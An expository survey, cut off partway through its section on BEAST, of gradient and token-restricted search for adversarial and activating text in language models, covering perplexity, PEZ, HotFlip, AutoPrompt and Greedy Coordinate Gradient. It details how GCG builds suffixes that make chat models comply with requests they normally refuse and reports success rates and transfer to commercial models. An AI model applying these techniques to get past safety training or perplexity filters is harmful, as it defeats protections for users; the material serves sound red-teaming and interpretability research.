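# Gradient search and model-guided token search for adversarial and activating text: how plausibility trades against effect

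## What the search looks for and how plausibility is scored

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A second program can start from a chosen response and search for an input that produces it. Some researchers use this kind of search to find adversarial text, which makes a model give an output its developers did not intend. Others use it to find activating text, which strongly activates a chosen neuron, direction or feature inside the model and so helps to show what that part responds to. Without further constraints, both kinds of search tend to return gibberish.

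Gradient search decides what to change by taking the derivative of the objective with respect to the numbers that represent the input, and it can end up at any string. Token-restricted search tries only words and word parts that a language model rates as reasonably probable in that position. Its results stay closer to ordinary language, but it can't reach many texts, possibly including those that score best on the objective. How much the restriction reduces the effect depends on the task and, to an awkward degree, on how one measures plausibility.

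### Tokens, embeddings and access

The units of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are roughly words. Words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 126,000 and 152,000 for two newer multilingual models. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The model produces text by drawing one token from such a distribution, adding it to the end and repeating the process.

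The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is the input to the first layer. The embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, one row per token, and a program normally looks up a row by its index. The textbook's chapter *Transformers* describes an equivalent method that represents the token as a one-hot vector. This vector has one slot for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by E gives the same row as the lookup.

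Looking up a token's embedding and multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix E give the same result when running the model. The difference matters a lot for search because the multiplication has a derivative and the lookup does not, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*. If g is the derivative of the objective with respect to the embedding, then the derivative with respect to slot j of the one-hot vector is the dot product of g with row j of E. One backward pass therefore gives a number for every token that could go at each position. These numbers are only estimates, because they hold for tiny changes to the vector and replacing a token is a larger change.

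Computing the derivative requires the model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models do not release. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs) from white-box access (which adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning). Grey-box access falls in between and offers some internals, such as token log-probabilities. Gradient search needs white-box access. Token-restricted search can work with just token probabilities when its target is an output, but these are often unavailable too. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities on request.

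Some commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. *DECK* (2026) could use them from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI stopped providing them starting with its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic never has. The same article says Google provides them for the 20 most likely tokens, but a user of Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. Researchers can compute log-probabilities themselves for models with downloadable weights, which helps explain why so much of this research uses small open models like Pythia-12B and Gemma 2 2B.

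### Two objectives

Write t for the text that the search may change. For adversarial text, the searcher chooses a target output y, consisting of tokens y₁ to yₘ, and tries to make it probable:

maximise log P(y | t) = log p(y₁ | t) + log p(y₂ | t, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | t, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

For activating text, the searcher chooses a part of the model and tries to make its activation large:

maximise f(t)

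Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, observe that searches for adversarial text and for activating text differ mainly in whether the target is in the model's output or its internal activations. Many of the same methods work for both.

In a harmless example of the output version, Thompson and colleagues looked for 12-token texts after which Pythia-12B would continue with "dog". They maximised the gap between the logit of "dog" and the highest logit of any other token. A logit is the raw score a model computes for a token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They rejected any text that contained the letters "dog", since the search otherwise often just repeated the target word. One result, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", has a gap of 3.24, which makes "dog" about 26 times (e to the power 3.24) as probable as the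 next most probable token.

For the interior version, the obvious candidate for f is a single neuron. Thompson and colleagues studied one in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases, and even more strongly to odd combinations of them. But it also responds, more weakly, to plenty of text unrelated to examples. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that models need to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

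A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an extra network that researchers train to pull the mixture apart. It converts the model's internal state x at some layer into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned in training, and σ is a function that keeps the entries of z from going negative. Training pushes x̂ towards x while pushing as many entries of z as possible to zero. Each entry of z is an SAE latent, which ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as a word, topic, language or style. The objective f(t) is the value of one chosen latent when the model processes t. A latent has a value at every token, so the objective must also specify which value to use. Cardoso and colleagues use the value at the last token of the text, whereas Graham,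 Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, optimise the maximum across tokens.

Setting a latent directly would be much easier than searching for text that activates it. Researchers also do this, in a method called steering. They add the latent's direction to the model's internal state, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes, and observe how the output changes. Steering shows what a latent does but not which texts activate it. To find those texts, researchers usually run a large corpus through the model and keep the passages with the highest activations. These passages are always real text, but the method can only find what the corpus contains, and scanning a whole corpus for one latent takes a lot of compute.

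### How many texts there are

Twelve tokens make about one line of print. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^12, or about 2.4 × 10^56, different texts of that length, and a vocabulary of 152,000 allows about 1.5 × 10^62.

Suppose instead that a language model narrows each position to 32 likely tokens. That leaves 32^12, or about 10^18, possible texts, which is one in every 2 × 10^38 of the original number. In the set-up of Thompson and colleagues, a single run scores about 77,000 candidate texts in some 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring all 10^18 texts would still take about 95 million years.

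Every method moves in small steps. The simplest method changes one token, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. A 12-token text has close to 600,000 neighbours that differ from it by one token, which is too many to try at each step, so a method has to pick a candidate set of a few dozen or few hundred replacements or additions to test. Gradient search picks these candidates by the derivative, while token-restricted search picks them by probability.

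A search that moves in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single permitted change improves, although a far better text exists elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues describe how this happens with a word that the tokenizer splits in two. Swapping in either half alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects both swaps and never reaches the whole word, which would have improved both fluency and activation. Graham and colleagues describe the same problem with changes that require several tokens to change together. When Cardoso and colleagues ran a gradient search several times from the same text, the median gap between the best and worst final activations across their test cases was 0.20 of the highest activation found in real text. A weak result from one run is therefore poor evidence that no strong text exists.

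Restricting the search to likely tokens doesn't solve this, and it can exclude a good answer. The "example" neuron also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a search limited to the 32 most likely tokens at each position would probably never try.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Hardly any of the 2.4 × 10^56 texts are language, and neither log P(y | t) nor f(t) includes a term that favors the ones that are. A search for plausible text therefore needs a built-in preference for it, which requires a way to score plausibility.

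The usual score comes from a language model. Take the probability that the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it, take the logarithm, average over the text and change the sign. The result is the cross-entropy, in nats per token when the logarithm is the natural one:

H(t) = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is e to the power H(t). Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.30, so the perplexity is e to the power 2.30, or 10. Multiplying the probabilities to get 0.001 and taking the cube root of 1/0.001 gives the same answer. A perplexity of 10 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. A model that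 spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give every text a perplexity of 50,000, which corresponds to an H(t) of 10.8 nats.

The score is averaged over tokens because the probability of a text shrinks with every token added, so long texts would otherwise always look worse than short ones. Length still has some effect, because the first tokens of a text have little or no context and are hard to predict, and they make up much of the average in a short text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. The mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above it to about 121. They treat anything below 6 nats as within the normal range for such slices.

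The "canine" text meets that standard, with a perplexity of 208, or 5.3 nats. To a human reader it looks like a fragment of a web page, which may be why it passes, since a collection like the Pile contains many such fragments.

Perplexity also depends on the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, report perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 for the same set of newspaper articles under three simple models that use zero, one and two preceding words respectively. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. If one method finds text of perplexity 50 and another finds text of perplexity 100, the comparison means little without knowing which model scored the texts.

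### Three meanings of "plausible"

People use the word for at least three different properties, and a text can have one without the others.

The narrowest sense of plausibility is that each token is likely in its context. Token-restricted search enforces this, commonly with a rule such as top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens at a position, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p and so allows more tokens where many continuations are likely. Average perplexity is a looser test. For example, a text with eleven tokens of probability 0.1 and one of probability one in a million has a perplexity of about 26, well below that of a typical slice of the Pile, even though it contains an absurd token.

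Plausibility can also mean that the whole text reads naturally, which likely tokens alone don't guarantee. A phrase repeated over and over becomes very predictable but doesn't read naturally. For this reason, Graham and colleagues set a floor as well as a ceiling, and accept only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats. The ceiling is lenient (9 nats is a perplexity of about 8,100), although they chose the band to fit the range they saw in human writing. On a subset of their examples, cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency. They also cite earlier work in which most scores of this type tracked human judgement poorly, and they note that their own measure favours generic sentences and repetition and depends on the scoring model. The 0.94 correlation is good evidence that the score separates jumbled words from sentences, but weaker evidence that a text at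 4 nats reads better than one at 5.

Finally, plausible can mean that the text could turn up in real use. "Exmaple" is misspelled and an improbable token sequence, but people often type it. A bank's customer service model is unlikely to receive a sentence about medieval roofing, however well written. Perplexity scores can't measure this kind of plausibility, because it depends on who uses the system and for what.

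Which kind of plausibility matters depends on why one wants plausible text. A researcher who hopes to learn what a latent responds to wants text a person can read. A tester looking for inputs that trigger bad behaviour before a model's release wants inputs that might actually occur afterwards, and Graham and colleagues rely heavily on this argument. An attacker, or a tester playing one, wants text that will pass a perplexity filter, which flags improbable inputs, so only the perplexity score matters, however the text reads.

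Of the reasons to prefer plausible text, readability is the most open to doubt. Cardoso and colleagues point out that activating text doesn't have to get past a filter, and that an unreadable string may still contain a recognizable word that explains the activation. When they added a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of improbable text, to a gradient search, human raters found the results no easier to interpret.

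## Gradient search: from continuous embeddings to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Gradient search came to text from images. To see what a neuron in an image model responds to, a program can start from random pixels, take the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, nudge them all in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. This works because a pixel can go from green to red in small steps, and every colour on the way is still a pixel. Between the word "green" and the word "red" there is nothing, as Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?*

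Early methods searched over continuous embeddings, which need not match real tokens, and converted the result to tokens afterwards. Most of them worked badly on language models, for reasons that help explain the design of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the usual baseline in later work. GCG uses real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which ones to try.

### Free embeddings and the rounding loss

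A model's first layer can take as input any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not it is the embedding of a token. The simplest gradient search therefore treats the embeddings as continuous values, like pixels. It takes many small steps from a starting point along the derivative of f, then rounds each vector to the embedding of the nearest token.

A toy example shows how rounding to the nearest token can undo the search's progress. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the activation is f(e) = −(e − 2)², and the vocabulary has tokens at 0, 1, 2 and 5. The search starts at 0, where f is −4, and climbs to e = 2, where f is 0. There is a token at 2, so rounding changes nothing. Without the tokens at 1 and 2, the search still climbs to e = 2, because the climb doesn't depend on the vocabulary. But the nearest token is now at 0, so rounding returns the search to its starting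 point. The only other token, at 5, is worse, with f = −9.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and even 152,000 tokens leave nearly all of that space empty. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimised free embeddings to excite chosen neurons. The search found vectors that excited the neurons but were hardly related to any word: their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

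*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) explains that the distance from an optimised embedding to the nearest tokens matters because it is often larger than the embedding's tolerance, meaning how far the embedding can move before its effect disappears.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) measured how much effect is lost when embeddings are replaced with real tokens. The task was harmless: find a 20-token suffix that makes a small model answer an English question in German. The search tried to reproduce the model's internal activations when it is steered towards German. With 20 free embeddings as the suffix, Gemma-2-2B answered 97% of 30 questions in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 93%. When Akar replaced each embedding with the nearest token, the German answers fell to zero.

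A search over real tokens with the same target reached 53% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen, so suitable tokens existed but weren't the ones nearest to the continuous solution. The 53% is a rough figure, since it rose to 70% when Akar ran the model at higher numerical precision. When Akar doubled the steering strength on Qwen, real tokens did better than free embeddings, reaching 97% compared with 70%. The free embeddings scored lower partly because the model often returned an empty answer.

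### Mixtures of tokens

A more constrained approach keeps the search near the embeddings of real tokens. It replaces the one-hot vector at each position with weights p that are never negative and add up to one, so the model receives p × E, a weighted average of token embeddings. The search adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, then keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

This rules out vectors far outside the vocabulary, but an average of many words is still an input that the model never met in training. Its activation may also say little about the activation of any single word in it. Poerner and colleagues therefore used a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which pushes the mixture towards a single token as the search goes on:

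p = softmax((log π + g) / τ)

Here π is the current distribution over tokens, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. With this noise, picking the token with the largest entry in p is the same as drawing a token at random from π. The temperature controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without the noise, two tokens with weights 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 they become 0.98 and 0.02. The search starts at a high temperature, where each position can blend many tokens, and slowly lowers the temperature until each position is almost a single token.

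Poerner and colleagues tested gradient search on a small network they had trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. They compared four gradient searches with a search through the captions for the five-word sequence that activated a neuron most. Free embeddings, unconstrained weights and plain softmax weights all produced lower activations than the caption search. Gumbel-softmax produced higher ones, by 16% to 43% in the seven examples they print.

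For one neuron, the best caption fragment was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, while the gradient search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64.5. (The misspelling comes from the network's dictionary.) For a neuron that helps to predict the word "race", the captions mentioned only horse racing, but the gradient search returned "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they". This is gibberish as a sentence, but it suggests that the neuron also responds to motorcycles, which the corpus search had missed.

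Bäuerle and Wexler tried the same technique on BERT, a much larger language model that Google published in 2018. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. In a successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. In many other runs, the search never got back to its starting activation. Allowing it to change only one word helped but didn't make it reliable. They don't report how often the search succeeded.

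They found two likely causes. For one sentence, they tested every word in the vocabulary at the free position and found that "hands" excited the neuron most. But the search had reduced the weight of "hands" to almost nothing while the mixture was still broad, which can happen because a token that contributes little to a blend may still be the best one on its own. The weight could not recover as the temperature fell, and the search ended up choosing among three word fragments that had little effect.

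The other cause is that a neuron may respond to one token but not to tokens with similar embeddings. In another sentence, the word "for" had a strong effect, but none of the tokens with the most similar embeddings had nearly as strong an effect. When a neuron is this selective, its activation forms a narrow peak, and the slope elsewhere gives little indication of where the peak is.

The same code did fairly well at recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially for early layers, so a simple bug is unlikely. Matching a whole layer probably gives the search much more guidance than raising a single number does.

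### Rounding at every step

To avoid ruining the result by rounding at the end, the search can round after every step, but a small step usually rounds back to the token it came from. In the toy example, the slope at 0 is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step goes to 0.4. The nearest token is still 0, so the search never leaves it.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem with a method called PEZ, which keeps a continuous version of the text that accumulates every step and a rounded version. PEZ computes the derivative at the rounded version and applies it to the continuous one. In the toy example, the continuous value goes from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.8, which rounds to the token at 1. The slope at 1 is 2, so the value then goes to 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which rounds to the token at 2. The slope there is zero, so the search stops at the best token.

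PEZ still needs useful tokens nearby. If we remove the tokens at 1 and 2, the continuous value climbs until it rounds to 5. The slope there pushes it back down until it rounds to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

PEZ worked well for describing pictures. Wen and colleagues used it to find short texts that an image generator could turn into a picture resembling a given one. On one set of pictures, eight tokens from PEZ scored 0.697 for similarity, compared with 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of keywords. PEZ's texts mixed real words with gibberish and emojis. The text for a photograph of a fire under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire".

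Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, returned to mixtures and controlled them more tightly. After each gradient step, their method moves the weights to the closest non-negative values that sum to one, by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This removes many tokens from the mixture entirely, whereas a softmax leaves every token some weight.

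A further correction limits how spread out the weights may be, using the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of their squares. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. In one example, on a model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, these steps narrowed each position to about ten tokens. The method also rounds the mixture to real text at every step, runs the model on that text, and keeps the best text found so far. It does this because a mixture can keep improving for a long time without its rounded version improving at all, which Geisler and colleagues saw in some runs.

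They credit the choice of relaxation with most of the improvement over the earlier Gumbel-softmax attack. The Gini correction seems to matter less. Adding it reduced the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so the difference could easily be chance. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) continues work on the problem by adding terms to the objective for the entropy of the mixture and for its divergence from the rounded version.

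### Estimating the effect of a swap

Another way to use the derivative is to start from real text and ask which single replacement would help most. Suppose position i holds token a, with embedding E_a, and g is the derivative of the objective with respect to the embedding at that position. If the objective were a straight line between the two embeddings, then replacing a with b would change it by

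Δ ≈ g · (E_b − E_a)

This is the first-order Taylor estimate. In terms of the one-hot vector, it is the derivative for slot b minus the derivative for slot a. The term for a is the same for every replacement, so ranking the replacements at one position only requires g · E_b.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this use of the estimate in *HotFlip*. They searched for letter changes that would make a network misclassify news articles, which it read letter by letter and sorted into four categories. An exact search would run the network once for every possible letter at every position, while HotFlip needs one forward pass, which runs the network from input to output, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives.

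When an attack needs several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising partial results and extends each one. Changing at most 10% of the letters, it fooled the network on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with 90% confidence. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). Such changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

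Adversarial changes to words were much harder to find than changes to letters. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the predicted sentiment, so it doesn't count as an error. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a new word only if it had the same part of speech as the old one and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also left common function words unchanged. Under these rules, they found adversarial versions, with one or two words changed, of only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. That is very low compared with the letter-level results, but they don't report a rate without the rules, so we can't tell how much the plausibility requirements reduced it.

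The estimate is only as good as the straight line behind it. In the toy example with all four tokens, the current token is at 0 and the slope there is 4:

| Replacement token | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| at 1 | +4 | +3 |
| at 2 | +8 | +4 |
| at 5 | +20 | −5 |

The error is the square of the distance, so it is 1 for the nearest token and 25 for the farthest. A search that used only the estimate would choose the token at 5 and get a worse result. A search that measured f for all three tokens would choose the token at 2, the best one. Measuring f for only the two tokens with the highest predictions would lead to the same choice.

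The same thing happens in real models. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that the estimate is most accurate close to the current token, but replacements aren't restricted to nearby tokens. Cardoso and colleagues measured the noise in the resulting ranking for GCG and found improvements spread almost evenly across much of it.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added the exact check in *AutoPrompt*. They wanted to find out what a model had already learned, so they searched for a few extra words that would make it good at a task without further training. For sentiment, the input was a film review followed by these extra words and a blank, and the model's prediction for the blank served as its answer. The search takes one position at a time, uses the dot product to pick the 10 or 100 most promising candidate tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

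With the words the search found, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sentence the researchers wrote themselves. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Shin and colleagues remark that people would have trouble coming up with such a prompt.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

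Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this into GCG. They searched for a suffix that makes a chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse, by maximizing the probability of an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help. The method works with any target. Akar also ran it with a harmless one, the opening words "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"), to get a model to answer English questions in German.

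The search starts with 20 placeholder tokens after the question. With the usual settings, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and the current suffix, and compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives. These are the ones that the first-order estimate expects to reduce the loss most.
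3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from the 256 kept for that position.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new suffix, and start again.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token in a suffix of 20. The gradient reduces these to 5,120, and the random draw picks about a tenth of those for the exact check. Over 500 steps, the model runs on about 256,000 candidates. Zou and colleagues note that these forward passes make up by far the largest part of the computation.

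In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 copies replaces the current suffix even if the copy has a higher loss. In the toy example, if the token at 5 were the only candidate, GCG would move there and f would fall from −4 to −9. This can help the search escape a local optimum, but the last suffix isn't necessarily the best one. Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss for their tests on other models.

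The main difference from AutoPrompt is that GCG spreads its forward passes over all the positions, while AutoPrompt chooses one position and uses them all there. Zou and colleagues tested both with 512 candidates per step, alongside PEZ and GBDA, a Gumbel-softmax attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2021. In the hardest test, the model had to output one exact string, on average 16 tokens long. The table gives the share of 100 strings that each method obtained from two open chat models with 7 billion parameters, followed by the average loss.

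| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% (2.9) | 0% (5.0) |
| PEZ | 0% (2.3) | 0% (4.5) |
| AutoPrompt | 25% (0.5) | 3% (0.9) |
| GCG | 88% (0.1) | 57% (0.3) |

The gap was smaller when any reply that tried to comply counted as a success. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt then reached 95% and GCG 99%, and on Llama 2 they reached 45% and 56%. Spreading the candidates over all positions seems to matter most when the target is hard to reach.

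The zeros for the continuous methods may partly reflect how well Zou and colleagues tuned them. In the easier test, GBDA reached only 4% on Vicuna. Geisler and colleagues tried more than a hundred configurations of GBDA and got 40% within 60 seconds on a Vicuna model of the same size. In the same time, their own projected gradient descent reached 87% and GCG reached 83%. Projected gradient descent also ran 28 steps per second, against 0.3 for GCG, because it doesn't have to test hundreds of candidates at every step. The comparison somewhat favours projected gradient descent, since Geisler and colleagues tuned it extensively and gave GCG 256 candidates per step, half the usual number. Still, it shows that a continuous search can match GCG on this kind of task if it handles the rounding well.

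GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the derivatives and losses over the requests, adding each new request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can combine several models in the same way if they share a tokenizer. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open models in 2023 also worked on some commercial models of the time. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, while the loss on the original models kept declining slowly.

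### Why the text comes out unreadable

None of these five steps measures whether the suffix is language. The 256 tokens at each position come from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments, punctuation and pieces of other languages, and the derivative ranks them only by their expected effect on the target. The random draw gives all 256 the same chance, and the exact check compares the copies only by how probable they make the target.

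The search can therefore produce a readable suffix only by chance, which almost never happens because readable texts are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Changing one token at a time makes this even less likely, because replacing a word in the middle of a sentence usually breaks the grammar. The search still accepts the change whenever it lowers the loss, and it does not select later changes for repairing the grammar.

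Akar tested whether a readable starting point makes a difference. The search for activations that go with German started from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's. The success rates stayed the same on Gemma-2-2B (87%) and Llama-3.2-3B (100%), and fell by one or two questions out of 30 on two Qwen models. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. Equal success rates don't prove this, because a suffix could stay readable and succeed just as often. They do show that starting from a sensible sentence didn't help the search, even though the sentence asked for German.

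Readable text with the same effect may still exist. Akar also searched for a single suffix that would work on many questions. The one for Gemma-2-2B was mostly unreadable and got German answers to 73% of new questions. The success rate was 70% after GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text, but zero after the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rewrote it. This case is easy because a plain request for German works and a strong model can infer the suffix's purpose, whereas many other targets have no such obvious wording.

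The unreadable results can still be informative. "Milkyway" and "campfire" describe the picture. Four of the five words that Poerner and colleagues found for one neuron are foods, which makes it fairly clear that the neuron responds to food.

The obvious way to get readable text is to add a fluency penalty to the loss. Geisler and colleagues mention that their objective could include a term favoring low perplexity, and Wen and colleagues found that fluency constraints helped their prompts transfer between models. With such a term, the search has two goals that can conflict, and someone has to decide how to weight them.

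### Model size and the choice of judge

Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023, and newer models have had more safety training. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests GCG on three open models of very different sizes and scores the attacks in two ways. A simple check counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and GPT-4o judges whether the reply is actually harmful.

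| Model | Parameters | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | not used | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that GCG becomes less effective as models grow, and suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes in which a search gets stuck more easily. The evidence for this is thin. The three models come from three companies that trained them differently, so size is only one of many differences. The searches were also short, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total. That is less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used, and a larger model might need more candidates.

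Other results don't follow the same pattern. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran GCG on HarmBench, a public set of test requests. It succeeded on 49% of them with Qwen2.5-3B, 17% with the larger but older Llama-2-7B, and only 5% with Qwen3-4B, which is slightly larger than the first model and a year newer. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its size. With Akar's harmless German target, where safety training doesn't interfere, four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters all answered in German at least 87% of the time, and the smallest did so no more often than the largest. Neither study tested models close to 20 billion parameters, so an effect of size could still appear in larger models.

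GPT-4o also judged replies to a set of programming requests harmful more often than replies to the standard requests. The rate was 63% compared with 40% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 12% compared with 4% for GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues think harmful intent is harder to recognise in code.

The two judges differ because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful, or nothing that makes sense. Akar found an even larger gap on Gemma-2-2B, where 91% of the replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase but a trained classifier counted only 27% as harmful. The high success rates in older work that relied on refusal phrases are therefore probably overstated.

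Tan and colleagues also tried a variant that occasionally accepts a worse suffix to escape local optima. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 69% to 74% when measured by the phrase check, but made no clear difference when measured with GPT-4o.

### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

GCG uses the gradient only to list candidates. Ciosek and colleagues mainly wanted to make GCG faster, but their experiment also bears on how accurate the gradient has to be. They recorded the model's internal state and the true gradient at many points during ordinary GCG runs, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the state at a middle layer. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient in steps 1 and 2 and keeps the rest of the method, including the exact check, the same.

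The success rates hardly changed. On HarmBench they went from 49.4% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 5.0% to 4.4% for Qwen3-4B, and all three changes were well within the margins of error. The search ran about 1.5 to 3 times as fast because it no longer needed a backward pass.

The same substitution lowered success rates much more in attacks that have no exact check. Ciosek and colleagues also changed the input embeddings directly, without converting them back to real tokens. With a single step along the gradient, using predictions lowered the success rate on Qwen3-4B from 12.6% to 6.8%. With ten steps, the rate fell from 35.6% to 3.9%, probably because the errors accumulated. A poor gradient matters less in GCG because a bad suggestion only wastes one of its many forward passes. The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in successful attacks per second,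 comes from the single-step attack on embeddings and doesn't apply to GCG.

Predicting the gradient still requires the model's weights, because the formula has to be fitted to true gradients. Ciosek and colleagues warn that a new model, objective or type of request may require a new fit.

Their experiment also leaves open how much the gradient contributes. They compared GCG with random suffixes, which succeeded on 6% of the HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 8% with Llama-2-7B, but they gave the model these suffixes without any search. They didn't run a fairer comparison, which would fill the candidate set with random tokens and keep the exact check.

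## BEAST: beam search over words the model itself predicts

GCG uses a gradient to pick candidate tokens, then checks them by running the model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduces BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), which keeps that check but takes its candidates from the model's own predictions. BEAST is about as simple as token-restricted search can be. It uses no gradient or fluency penalty, and it never changes a token it has already chosen.

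### The algorithm

Beam search keeps several unfinished texts, extends each one, and drops the lower-scoring results. Text generators normally use it to find probable text. BEAST takes its extensions from the model's predictions but keeps the texts that score best on the objective. The searcher sets the number of texts to keep (k1), the number of next tokens to try for each (k2), and the final length (L).

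1. Run the model on the fixed prompt and draw k1 different tokens from its next-token distribution. Each token starts one text.
2. For each text, draw k2 different next tokens from the model's distribution after that text. Probable tokens have a better chance in the draw.
3. Add each token to the end of its text, which gives k1 × k2 candidates.
4. Score every candidate with the objective.
5. Keep the k1 best candidates and return to step 2, until the texts have L tokens.

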